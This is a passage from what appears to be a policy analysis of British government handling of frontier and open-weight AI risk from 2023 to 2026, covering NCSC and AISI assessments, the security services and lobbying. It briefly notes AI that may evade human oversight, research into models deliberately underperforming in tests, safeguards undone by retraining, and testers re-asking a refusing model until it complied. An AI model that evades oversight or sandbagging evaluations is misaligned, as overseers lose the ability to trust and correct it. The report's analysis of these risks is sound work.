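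AI did appear in the plans for a Regulating for Growth Bill. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the briefing notes from the Prime Minister's Office, describes the bill's two main parts. One would strengthen the duty on regulators such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive to consider economic growth, and let ministers tell them what growth means in their field. The other would create regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which the government temporarily relaxes a rule so that a business can test a new product in real conditions.

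One of the proposed sandboxes is for crewless ships. British shipping law is written for ships with a master and seafarers on board, so it is unclear how an autonomous vessel could comply. In a sandbox, ministers could suspend the relevant rules for a few vessels, monitor the results, and make the change permanent if the trial went well. The notes also mention AI medical devices and sandboxes for AI products in several industries at once. They say there will be protections for consumers, workers and human rights, and that the bill "is not about deregulation".

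The bill serves a different purpose from the one Labour had promised. Sandboxes help companies that want to use AI in heavily regulated industries. A developer who publishes model weights in Britain breaks no general rule on release, so a sandbox has no such rule to relax. The growth duty applies to regulators, none of which had the power to stop a model's release.

Start-ups had more reason to be pleased. Dom Hallas, who runs the lobby group Startup Coalition, described the bill as a way to stop regulation from slowing growth (Hallas, in *The King's Speech*). The government claimed in its notes that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. The think tank Policy Connect said sandboxes were useful but no substitute for legislation, and wondered whether an AI bill might still arrive that year.

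The speech did list one measure closer to frontier security, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. In May, ministers presented it as a defence against cyber attacks in general. In the autumn, they would try to extend it to AI incidents.

Peers returned to the subject on 16 July, four days before Keir Starmer left office. One pointed out that AISI had no power to compel companies to work with it and asked when regulation would come. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the government would "legislate where we need to" and preferred rules that suited each sector. Another peer asked whether Britain would follow Australia, which he said was adopting mandatory standards for AI. The minister talked about data centres, skills and drug discovery, and did not repeat the promise of binding requirements on the most powerful models.

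## Where did the security officials' concerns go?

After 2023, government specialists kept studying openly released models, and by mid-2026 they had better evidence about them than they had at the time of Bletchley. They published most of it in NCSC threat assessments and on AISI's website. Ministers wrote about AI at length in the 2025 National Security Strategy but did not discuss open models. AISI's researchers came closest to calling for limits on open release when they listed withholding the weights of high-risk systems as one option for developers.

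### Two assessments from the NCSC

On 24 January 2024, less than three months after Bletchley, the NCSC published its first assessment of how AI would affect cyber attacks, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. Its analysts drew on classified intelligence, industry and academic sources, and they expressed their confidence in the same standard terms as the intelligence-based paper of 2023. The NCSC published a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025, after ministers had launched the Action Plan and renamed AISI.

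| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks in general | AI will almost certainly increase their volume and impact over two years | AI will almost certainly increase their frequency and intensity |
| Unskilled attackers | AI lowers the barrier, and helps them most in deceiving people | Criminals who sell AI tools as a service will help novices, from a low base |
| The most advanced uses | Highly likely to stay with well-resourced groups | Only highly capable states can use AI's full potential in the near term |
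| Fully automated advanced attacks | No judgement | Unlikely to 2027 |
| Freely available models | "Publicly available" models largely spare attackers from building their own | The release of capable open-source models likely lowers the barrier for attackers and defenders |

The first assessment uses the phrase "publicly available", which covers both a chatbot on a company's website and a file of weights. The government's cyber specialists thought such models were especially useful for spear-phishing, which is sending deceptive messages to chosen people. They did not consider whether an attacker would do better with an open model than a closed one, even though the government had recently warned about open release.

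In 2025 the NCSC wrote that most groups, apart from the most capable states, were almost certain to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. A criminal gang can't afford to train a large model from scratch, but it can download one and train it a little further on examples of malicious code to make a narrow tool for one kind of attack. The NCSC judged that the release of capable open-source models "likely" made this easier. "Likely" is a fairly cautious term, ranking below "highly likely", which means 80 to 90 per cent.

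The judgement is more precise than the 2023 warning in Annex B, which had no probability attached. It is also more even-handed, because the analysts thought defenders would benefit too. But none of the six key judgements at the front of the assessment mentions open-source models, so a minister who read only the summary would have missed this judgement.

The same analysts expected skilled criminals to focus on bypassing the safeguards of existing models, then sell the resulting tools to others. If that works well enough, gangs have less need for open models, so releasing one adds less risk.

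The NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely now looks less reliable. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. These results don't prove the NCSC wrong, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

The NCSC's advice is for people who might be attacked, or who build AI into their own systems. In early 2025 it worked with DSIT to produce an AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which the NCSC said would form the basis of an international standard. In April 2026 it joined ministers in an open letter to business leaders. IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026) quotes their warning that models are "becoming capable of doing work that previously required rare expertise", such as finding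 weaknesses in software.

WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* summarises the remedies, which were familiar: company boards should take cyber security seriously, and firms should get certified under the Cyber Essentials scheme and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings. A hospital that did all of this would be safer whichever kind of model an attacker used. The NCSC's job is to help organisations defend themselves, so its lack of advice on whether developers should publish weights is weak evidence of what its analysts thought of the practice.

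### The strategy and the registers

The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025), published on 24 June, never mentions open-source or open-weight models in its passages on AI. Ministers had fewer excuses for this omission because the strategy covers "all aspects of national security".

The strategy's national security agenda for AI has three parts. The first is to build up data, research, talent and infrastructure, including the AI Growth Zones from the Action Plan. The second is to speed up the use of AI in business, public services and defence. Only the third, to "advance understanding of security risks", concerns danger. Even there, ministers said they aimed to build trust, ensure safe adoption, manage economic disruption and unlock opportunities. They promised to maintain AISI, which they called a "central plank", and to develop the NCSC's expertise.

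In his foreword to the strategy, Keir Starmer argued that economic security is national security, and the strategy rejects a "defensive crouch" in which the government mainly manages risk. A new data centre could therefore count as a contribution to national security.

Ministers were still concerned about proliferation, the spread of dangerous technology to more people. They warned that new chemical and biological weapons might be developed and spread, that some new technologies would reach a wider range of hostile groups, and that technology was making it easier to enter organised crime. They also expected that it would be hard for regulation and safety standards to keep up with innovation. In 2023, officials had linked such concerns to the publication of model weights, but the UK government did not do so in 2025, in the same month that Kyle postponed the frontier law again.

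AI first appeared in the government's national risk register in 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Tech Monitor reported that the possible effects ranged from more harmful misinformation to a less competitive economy. According to Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*, officials also recognised that someone might use advanced AI to launch cyber attacks on Britain.

The label "chronic" matters because the register concentrates on acute risks, which are emergencies to which officials can assign a likelihood and an impact. Chronic risks develop over years. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published separately in July 2025, covers 26 of them. One of the four risks under technology and cyber security is the effects of AI's use and capabilities. The others include reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

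The publication of a dangerous model doesn't fit neatly into either category. It happens on a particular day, like a flood or an explosion, but it may cause no harm that day, and the weights stay available for years. Emergency planners can rehearse for a 48-hour power cut more easily than for a file that might help someone cause one at any time.

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a written question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to including them. He said in his answer, recorded in Hansard, that the government kept all risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk.

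The next register came out on 14 July 2026, six days before Starmer left office. Defence Online (2026) reported seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats, and linked the update to AI's effect on the sophistication and spread of cyber attacks. In a paper on resilience published the same day, the government also blamed frontier AI for faster and larger attacks and promised a National Cyber Action Plan, according to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026). So AI was becoming more prominent in the government's emergency planning before the change of prime minister, at least as a cause of cyber attacks.

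### What the intelligence chiefs said

Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, warned in his annual speech on 16 October 2025 that MI5 needed to prepare for AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control". Most of the speech was about threats from hostile states and terrorists, as Al-Monitor's *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025) reports.

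McCallum, the head of MI5, said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, though he was not predicting a Hollywood film. The Independent reported that British spies were already working on the problem. Two years after officials had presented loss of control as a matter on which experts disagreed, McCallum was treating it as something his staff should prepare for. This suggests that concern about frontier AI had not simply faded.

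McCallum also described present dangers. According to NewsX's *UK spy chief warns of AI danger though not disaster movie doom*, terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to research targets, and hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks. Both open and closed models could help with any of these. His quoted remarks about loss of control concern how independently a system acts, not who holds its weights.

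The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, had given his first major speech in late 2024. The accompanying press release, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, covered AI briefly, repeating the January 2024 finding that criminals were using it to mount more attacks and do more damage. It focused more on ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, its two assessments are a better guide to GCHQ's thinking on open models than a speech like this.

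### AISI's advice to developers

AISI wrote about open weights in much more detail. After several powerful open-weight models came out in the summer of 2025, its researchers responded with *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. They called such systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation", but warned that they could spread dangerous abilities quickly and irreversibly.

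They thought two measures mattered most. One was to filter harmful material out of the training data. In research with the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that this could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added after training. Someone with a few dozen examples can undo those later defences in minutes. But to filter the data, a developer has to search an enormous quantity of text, will make mistakes and may throw out useful science along with the dangerous parts.

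The other measure was a full-access audit, in which outside testers get a model's weights before release and retrain it to see how much harm it could do. Officials had suggested something similar in 2023, and AISI now wanted such audits to inform the decision whether to release a model.

The researchers also described staged deployment, in which a developer widens access step by step and watches what happens. This is close to the government's 2023 advice to try reversible forms of release first. They added that taking down a download page after discovering a problem could still slow a model's spread, and that keeping a high-risk system's weights private could be "a strong defence" against many of the dangers.

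The 2023 advice had survived, but with less authority. The government had published the original just before an international summit, when the prime minister was personally promoting the subject. In 2025, UK AISI presented its ratings of the different measures as the best guesses of technical researchers on one team. A developer could reasonably treat the ratings as expert opinion rather than as something the British government expected it to act on.

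AISI returned to the subject in December 2025 in its first public survey of the field, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Officials had complained in 2023 that nobody knew whether chatbots helped would-be weapon makers more than a web search did. The report addressed that question, finding that the odds of people without a scientific background writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone. Writing a procedure is far from carrying it out, and the result does not distinguish open models from closed ones. It does suggest that a capable model released without safeguards could add to the risk.

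By late 2025 AISI was still finding weaknesses in every system it tested, but the best safeguards had improved a great deal since its early work. Two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 in the effort experts needed to get past their safeguards for some kinds of harmful request. As closed models become harder to misuse, an equally capable open model gives a malicious user a bigger advantage.

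The report also found that small open models trained specifically to change people's minds could rival larger, more expensive ones. Someone planning a campaign of political manipulation might therefore not need access to a frontier model.

UK AISI said it was "actively working to monitor and manage" the risks of open models, but did not explain how it would manage them. In the UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described working with developers to find weaknesses in leading systems and fix them "before they are widely used". That approach works for an open model only if the developer brings the model to AISI before publishing it.

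### A shorter lead over open models

How long closed models stay ahead of open ones is central to these concerns, and AISI at first had only rough estimates. In the December report, it used outside data on general ability, which put the gap at 4 months on one measure and 8 on another. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said open models might be 5 to 7 months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

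The next month AISI published its own measurements for cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the 4-to-7-month gap mentioned earlier. The wider gap of 6 to 10 months came from AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before.

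Longer simulated attacks were harder for both models. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that wasn't at the frontier even then, so the headline range makes V4-Pro look slightly better than it was on this kind of task. AISI regarded the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

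Safeguards barely hindered the testers, because when V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, they asked again until it complied. The open models were also cheap. At advertised prices, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, a closed model, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open one, so an attacker could make around 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Seventy attempts by a weaker model may not achieve what a stronger one can do in a single attempt, but V4-Pro was also much cheaper on the tasks that both models solved every time, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

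AISI cautioned that it had tested only cyber skills, so the gap might not be the same in biology. It had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tried every way of getting the best out of them. It also did not claim that open models would match the jumps of April 2026 on the same schedule. If they did, equivalents of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would be available to download between August and November.

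### What the gap means for testing closed models

Suppose AISI receives a closed model on 1 February and finds that it can break into a typical company's network. The developer adds filters, sets up monitoring for suspicious accounts and launches the model on 1 March. The test has made that model safer, but if open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, an open model with similar capabilities and no effective safeguards will appear between July and October, perhaps from a laboratory that has never dealt with AISI.

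The test has therefore given British defenders five to eight months' warning, provided UK AISI passes on what it learned. It calls the gap "preparation time". Banks could use this time to replace old software, and defenders with access to the closed model could use that model to look for weaknesses before attackers find them. With the 2025 lag, defenders would have had seven to eleven months.

Testing a closed model before release improves the safeguards on that model for as long as people use it. It also gives early warning of capabilities that will soon be available without safeguards. That warning gets shorter as the lag does, and it would also get shorter if AISI lost its early access. In this example, defenders would lose a month of warning if AISI saw the model only on launch day.

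A lag of a few months can mean a substantial difference in ability, because the frontier is moving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its November estimate had been eight months. At the faster rate, a frontier model can handle tasks 2^(*m*/4.7) times as long as a model *m* months behind can, which is about 1.8 times as long for a lag of 4 months and 2.8 times for 7.

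So if the best closed model can reliably do work that takes an expert ten hours, the best open one can do work that takes roughly three and a half to five and a half hours. This conversion is rough because AISI estimated the lag and the doubling time in different ways, but it suggests that closed models still have a substantial lead at any given moment. That lead doesn't protect a hospital if the open model is already good enough to get into its network.

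A British testing regime also cannot control the lag. AISI expects it to depend on how much computing power open-model developers can get and whether they keep publishing their weights. The strongest open models in its tests came from China, where Britain has very little influence over either factor.

### Money and staff

AISI expanded throughout this period, mostly while ministers were talking chiefly about economic growth. Its technical team had passed 30 researchers by 2024, according to AISI, and in January 2026 ministers said the institute had more than 100, though the two figures may not count exactly the same people.

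The 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million to last several years. By late 2026, the Associated Press's comparison with the American institute implied that AISI had an annual budget of about $80 million. The government could easily have let AISI shrink if it had lost interest in frontier risks, especially as no law required it to keep AISI.

None of these figures shows how much AISI spent on open models, or even on misuse. The same staff tested closed models, studied emotional dependence on chatbots and investigated whether AI systems deliberately underperform in tests. One AISI team also relies on open weights to study how models work internally. The budget is good evidence of a commitment to understanding frontier AI, but not of a position on open release.

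### Faded, moved, or never a policy?

Concern about the misuse of open models faded from ministers' publications but grew among specialists at the NCSC and AISI. The National Security Strategy and the Action Plan were both natural places to discuss such misuse, and neither did. The NCSC had no separate judgement on open-source models in January 2024 but had one by May 2025. AISI moved from general warnings to measurements, and its website gave the impression that the problem was becoming more urgent.

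A second account is that the concern moved into technical and classified work. There is good evidence of links between AISI and the security services. Asked in March 2026 about the government's modelling of frontier risks, Narayan said that AISI worked with the "national security community", though he also mentioned AI's potential for growth in the same sentence (Hansard). The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings go to "national security partners" as well as companies. The Home Office also had a part in the work through the criminal misuse team.

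GCHQ, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency had all contributed to the 2023 papers, so much of the expertise had not moved. But ministers stopped presenting its conclusions themselves. Much of the later work was public. AISI put its most worrying results about open models on a website, where they received far less attention than a prime minister's speech would have.

The third account, which explains the most, is that Britain never had an operational policy on open release, meaning instructions for officials on what to do when a developer was about to publish a dangerous model. The 2023 papers proposed no restriction, the postponed bill apparently contained no power to stop a release, and the NCSC's advice was for defenders, so the Action Plan had little to reverse. This account also explains how the government could fund research into the dangers of open weights and take Meta's money for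 a fellowship on open models without seeing a contradiction that it needed to resolve.

The objection to this account is that the government once advised developers to start with releases they could reverse, and later ministers let that advice be reduced to a list of options from AISI's researchers. This was a modest but real loss. Ministers could have repeated the advice in 2025 without passing a law or spending money.

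Secrecy limits how far anyone outside government can test these accounts. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) describes itself as the "external version" of an internal assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment. The internal assessment might contain a scenario about an open model, or it might treat open and closed models alike. Officials may have advised ministers to discourage certain releases and been overruled, or they may never have raised the issue. They may also have phoned developers privately and persuaded one to wait, in which case the public would find out only if the company chose to talk about it.

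The published intelligence judgements have a similar limitation. When the NCSC says that open-source releases "likely" help attackers, outsiders can't tell whether its analysts watched criminals adapt a particular model or reasoned from public research. Direct observation would be much stronger evidence of harm, but publishing it might show attackers which model works best. Parliament has tried to learn more. The Commons Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) is a letter about frontier AI models, sent on 25 June and published in September.

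## Why did ministers change their emphasis?

After the 2024 election, ministers published a growth plan that left out misuse, delayed the frontier AI bill and, from mid-2025, became more favourable to open models. These changes had more than one cause. The new government's need for economic growth best explains the plan. Pressure from the US government, real or expected, probably did more to delay the bill, and worry about foreign suppliers explains much of the interest in open models.

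### The order of events

Donald Trump's return to office and the shock caused by DeepSeek's R1 model both came too late to explain the Action Plan. Peter Kyle confirmed in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025) that he had commissioned it in July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Kyle commissions the Action Plan |
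| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the American election |
| 13 January 2025 | The government publishes the plan |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 14 February 2025 | Kyle renames AISI |
| Late February 2025 | Labour sources say the frontier bill is on hold |
| July 2025 | The government announces the Meta-funded fellowship |
| September 2025 | Trump and Keir Starmer sign a technology deal |

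Trump's election victory is harder to rule out as a cause than his inauguration, because it came ten weeks before the action plan was published, which left time to adjust the text. Without an earlier draft to compare, outsiders can't tell whether anyone changed it.

### A government short of money

Labour had promised the highest sustained growth in the G7. Matt Clifford wrote in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan that it was "hard to imagine" achieving this without AI, which he thought might be the government's "single biggest lever" for its main goals.

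Ministers had few other ways to find money. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history by the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that Labour had promised not to raise taxes on working people, that borrowing was becoming more expensive, and that earlier governments had already spent a decade looking for efficiency savings. The Tony Blair Institute was predicting that AI could save the public sector up to £40 billion a year. That estimate was speculative, but officials had never put a figure on the harm from open release, so ministers had only a list of concerns to weigh against it.

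Ministers also pushed other regulators to support growth, as we would expect if growth was the reason for the change. In October 2024 they opened the promised Regulatory Innovation Office. In January 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority got a new interim chair. Ministers had reportedly pushed out his predecessor to send a "pro-growth message", according to *Revealed*, Democracy for Sale's investigation into technology companies' access to the government.

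But Britain already needed growth when Rishi Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit, since productivity was weak and business investment was stagnant. Labour needed it just as badly in June 2024, when, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*, Kyle said that the party would legislate to make frontier laboratories release their safety data. He evidently didn't think then that such a law would hinder growth.

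*From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that most of the economic gain will come from using AI, so careful rules for a few developers need not reduce it much. A serious accident might do more economic damage, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island did to American nuclear power. Ministers who delayed the AI bill for the sake of growth were therefore probably worried more specifically that American companies would invest elsewhere. Kyle said in 2024 that he was dealing with companies "outspending our entire British state" on innovation and that ministers should show some humility.

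### Washington

Chi Onwurah feared that ministers had delayed the bill to please the Trump administration (TechRepublic). If they had, they would probably have kept promising it until Trump's return made it awkward, and then retreated.

That is roughly what happened, though the retreat took a while. Kyle promised to legislate in 2025 on the day after the American election, 6 November 2024, according to the list of ministerial meetings published by DSIT (2025). A week before the inauguration, ministers promised a consultation on the bill. About a month after the inauguration, party sources were briefing that the bill would have to wait.

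British ministers had planned to talk to Washington about the law from the start; in July 2024 Feryal Clark, then AI minister, said in a written answer that they would discuss the two countries' approaches (Hansard). At that point Biden's executive order required American developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests, so a British law would have fitted reasonably well with American policy. Trump's officials then began reviewing what, if anything, to keep from Biden's order, and by February 2025 the bill could look like defiance of the United States instead of cooperation.

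The story's anonymous sources disagreed, however. According to Computing, one senior Labour figure said there were still "no hard proposals" for the law. Another suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas but that ministers were reluctant to introduce it because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If the first source was right, ministers had little legislation to delay, but if the second was, investment concerned them at least as much as diplomacy, and the bill may have been in trouble before Trump took office.

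AISI's new name fits the theory of American influence better. Axios reported it alongside the American turn away from safety, days after JD Vance, the vice-president, told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that Kara Frederick, who later joined Trump's staff, had called the term "AI safety" "radioactive in some very conservative circles". Dropping the word was an easy way to avoid an argument, since AISI kept testing for the same extreme dangers. But Britain was not copying an American decision. Members of Congress had already proposed removing "safety" from the American institute's name, but that happened only later in 2025.

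Kyle also dealt directly with Sriram Krishnan, who later became the White House's senior adviser on AI. They met on 17 December 2024, and DSIT recorded the subject as "AI adoption and opportunities". They met again in September 2025, after Kyle had moved to the business department. According to MLex's *UK, US officials meet to discuss AI, tech and trade* (2025), they and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, discussed the AI part of a planned technology partnership.

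Trump and Starmer signed the resulting Tech Prosperity Deal later that month. The deal cannot have caused the Action Plan, published eight months earlier, or Kyle's decision three months earlier to put off legislation to the next session of Parliament. It did give ministers more to lose by annoying Washington, but no public evidence shows that this was why they became vaguer about the bill that November.

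### Access to ministers, and influence over them

Some critics think the technology companies got the policy they wanted. Writing in the left-wing magazine Chartist in autumn 2026, Frank Hansen argued that Labour had largely adopted Big Tech's free-market line and that the deal with Trump had committed the party to it. He named party figures who he believed had shaped the policy, but cited no record of what they did.

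There is strong evidence that the technology industry had access to the government. Democracy for Sale counted 161 meetings between them in Labour's first six months. Ministers held 90 of these with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and senior officials held another 47. The other 24 were between ministers and two lobby groups.

The Guardian reported in May 2025 that Kyle had met people in or close to the sector 28 times in six months. In *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, he admitted without apology that he met the industry 70 per cent more than his predecessor had. He also said that 28 meetings came to around two a week, although it is closer to one. But meetings with the largest companies were becoming more frequent. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) found 15 with seven American companies in the first three months of 2025.

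The official records include a little detail about what was discussed. Over three days in October 2024, Kyle met Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, among others, to discuss AI in Britain, "including regulatory environment, and investment opportunities". So companies that might invest were discussing regulation and investment in the same meetings. Three days later he met the Ada Lovelace Institute to discuss AI safety and regulation.

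A second list from DSIT (2025) shows that Kyle met Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and the British data-centre company Nscale between 6 and 8 January 2025 about the Action Plan's objectives. The plan came out on 13 January, so it was late to be rewriting a document of 50 recommendations. The timing looks suspicious, but ministers may simply have wanted to brief companies they hoped would praise the plan.

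The most revealing document records a 25-minute meeting on 24 July 2024, at which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed to give Kyle an industry "sense check" on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety". Governments rarely offer that role to companies they plan to regulate, but the document doesn't show that Hassabis asked for a weaker law. In May 2023 he had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month he and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also met Sunak, discussed how severe the risk was, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Their access to Downing Street thus helped to produce the Bletchley summit. If the same people had access to the prime minister both before the government became more worried about safety and before it became less worried, that access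 cannot explain the direction of the change.

The industry did not all want the same thing, either. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, urged Congress to keep the American safety institute. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute, which enthusiastically supported AI in government, thought frontier systems might need "a more centralised and proactive approach" than existing regulators could provide.

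Meta had the clearest interest in British policy on open models. In November 2024 it invited more than 200 programmers to London to build public-service tools with its Llama model. The winning team designed an assistant to help accident and emergency staff decide which patients to see first. A Meta executive said the event was "focused on the priorities of the Labour party", according to *Meta pushes AI bid for UK public sector forward*, and Clark said that government could adopt AI "such as Meta's open-source model". Meta (2024) also quoted her calling it "inspiring" to discuss how open-source AI could serve the public.

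Two months later, the Action Plan did not mention open-weight models, so if Meta had asked for an endorsement, it had not yet got one. Meta had more success by July 2025. It launched a report with the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, arguing that government should treat open-source AI as a genuine option, and a week later it announced the $1 million fellowship. Meta paid for a programme that used its own kind of product, which is fairly direct evidence of influence on a small project but weak evidence of influence on frontier security policy.

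Other companies made agreements that summer. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* reports that Google Cloud agreed to help public bodies replace ageing computer systems and to train up to 100,000 workers in AI and digital skills by 2030. OpenAI signed a voluntary memorandum with the government the same month. These deals gave ministers reasons to stay on good terms with the companies, but both came after the bill had been delayed.

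Much of the evidence that could settle the question is not public. When asked for papers on five of Kyle's meetings in 2024, including one with Meta four days after Labour took office and a round table on AI regulation, the department released only part of what it held. DSIT's *Response* (2025) cites reasons including national security, commercial confidentiality and the need for a "safe space" in which companies and officials can discuss policy. Political advisers do not have to publish their meetings. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* says it took a year of freedom of information requests to confirm the meetings, and that Trump's priorities came up at one of them.

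### Dependence on foreign suppliers, and DeepSeek

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that open models would help Britain become what Starmer called an "AI maker not an AI taker" (Meta). Clifford had used almost the same phrase in the Action Plan, but he was arguing for British companies at the frontier.

Ministers partly accepted Kaplan's argument. According to TechInformed, DSIT presented open-source AI as a way to control costs and build "sovereign capabilities" for critical infrastructure and national security. The timing also fits, because ministers grew more enthusiastic about open models through 2026, as access to the best American systems began to look less certain.

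Ministers who worried about dependence mainly tried to buy from British companies, and open models were a cheap addition. The state's Sovereign AI unit ran a £100 million competition for British start-ups working on problems such as NHS waiting lists and cyber security, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The competition was worth many times Meta's grant.

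DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, strengthened the case for open models. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and by DeepSeek's own tests it was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent as investors wondered whether good models needed so many of its chips. This was encouraging for the UK, which had little computing power.

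R1 was also alarming, because a laboratory that Britain could not regulate had come close to the frontier and released its model for free. A minister could have taken R1 as a reason to embrace open models or to fear them, and Kyle did a little of each in his Munich speech.

Kyle's diary lists no meeting from January to March 2025 with DeepSeek as its subject. On 10 February he met Mitchell Baker of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, "to discuss Open-Source AI", but that was one of seven meetings that day. Clark had praised open models two months before DeepSeek's R1 model existed, so DeepSeek probably sped up an interest that ministers already had.

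### Did officials decide that the risk was small?

A better reason for ministers to say less about open models might have been that officials had examined those of 2023 and 2024 and concluded that they added little to what criminals could already do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* supports part of this argument. It says the models of early 2024 were unlikely to increase the risk of serious misuse, and cites studies in which systems at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, slightly helped laypeople plan a biological attack but did not help experts.

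That is the judgement of researchers outside government, and GPT-4 is a closed model. The closest official equivalent is Patrick Vallance's remark in November 2024 that the frontier law was meant for future systems. He implied that existing systems were tolerable, but did not distinguish open models from closed ones.

The NCSC and AISI papers of 2025 show officials becoming more worried, rather than citing test results as a reason to relax. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also found the models of mid-2025 "more concerning" than those of early 2024. Ministers might have stayed quiet in 2024 because they believed marginal risk was low, but that was a poor reason to stay quiet a year later.

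### Was Bletchley the exception?

The government's turn to safety in 2023 may have been a temporary departure from its earlier approach. Boris Johnson's ministers were already calling their approach to digital regulation "pro-innovation" in 2021. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government told regulators to concentrate on high risks and leave "hypothetical" ones alone. In its March 2023 white paper, it said it was premature to regulate large language models. After AISI was created, the chair of a Lords committee asked about the government's "pivot away and shift in emphasis" since that white paper, according to evidence published by UK Parliament.

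Even AISI began as a taskforce meant to secure "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models and encourage wide adoption of the technology. Sunak's government set aside £100 million for it in spring 2023. Within months Sunak had redirected it towards safety, and by November it had become the AI Safety Institute. Clifford also connects the two periods, since he led the preparations for Bletchley before he wrote the Action Plan.

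Sunak did not propose a law either. Shortly after the summit, Onwurah's predecessor as committee chair asked Michelle Donelan whether to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament, and she said no (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee). If ministers never intended to restrict open release, there is no change of intention to explain.

But events in 2024 cast doubt on the idea that nothing really changed. That February, the Conservative government accepted that every country would eventually want "targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable systems. Towards the end of its time in office, it was widely rumoured to be planning legislation, most likely on frontier models, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). Kyle had called Sunak an "inaction man" for offering too little after Bletchley. By the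 summer of 2024, Labour had promised binding rules and the Conservatives seemed to be heading towards them. A long habit of light regulation explains why Labour found it easy to retreat from its promise, but not why it made the promise or why it retreated when it did.

### Ranking the explanations

1. Economic growth has the best support. Ministers said openly that it was their purpose, they acted on it before Trump's election, and they applied it to regulators that had nothing to do with frontier AI.
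2. Continuity comes close behind, because the preference for light regulation is on paper from 2021 onwards. It ranks second because Labour had promised to break with it.
3. The wish to stay close to Washington is a good explanation for the timing of the bill's delay and a plausible one for AISI's new name. It rests largely on anonymous sources who disagreed about whether there was a bill to delay.
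4. Dependence on foreign suppliers has firm support in ministers' own statements, but only as a reason for using open models. It says nothing about why they stopped discussing misuse.
5. Lobbying has the most detailed records and the weakest link between those records and a decision. A note of a company asking Kyle to delay the frontier bill would move it well up the list.
6. A belief that open models added little risk comes last. No minister or official is on record as giving it as a reason, and the government's own specialists were becoming more worried at the time.

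## Did the concern return in 2026, and does it cover open models?

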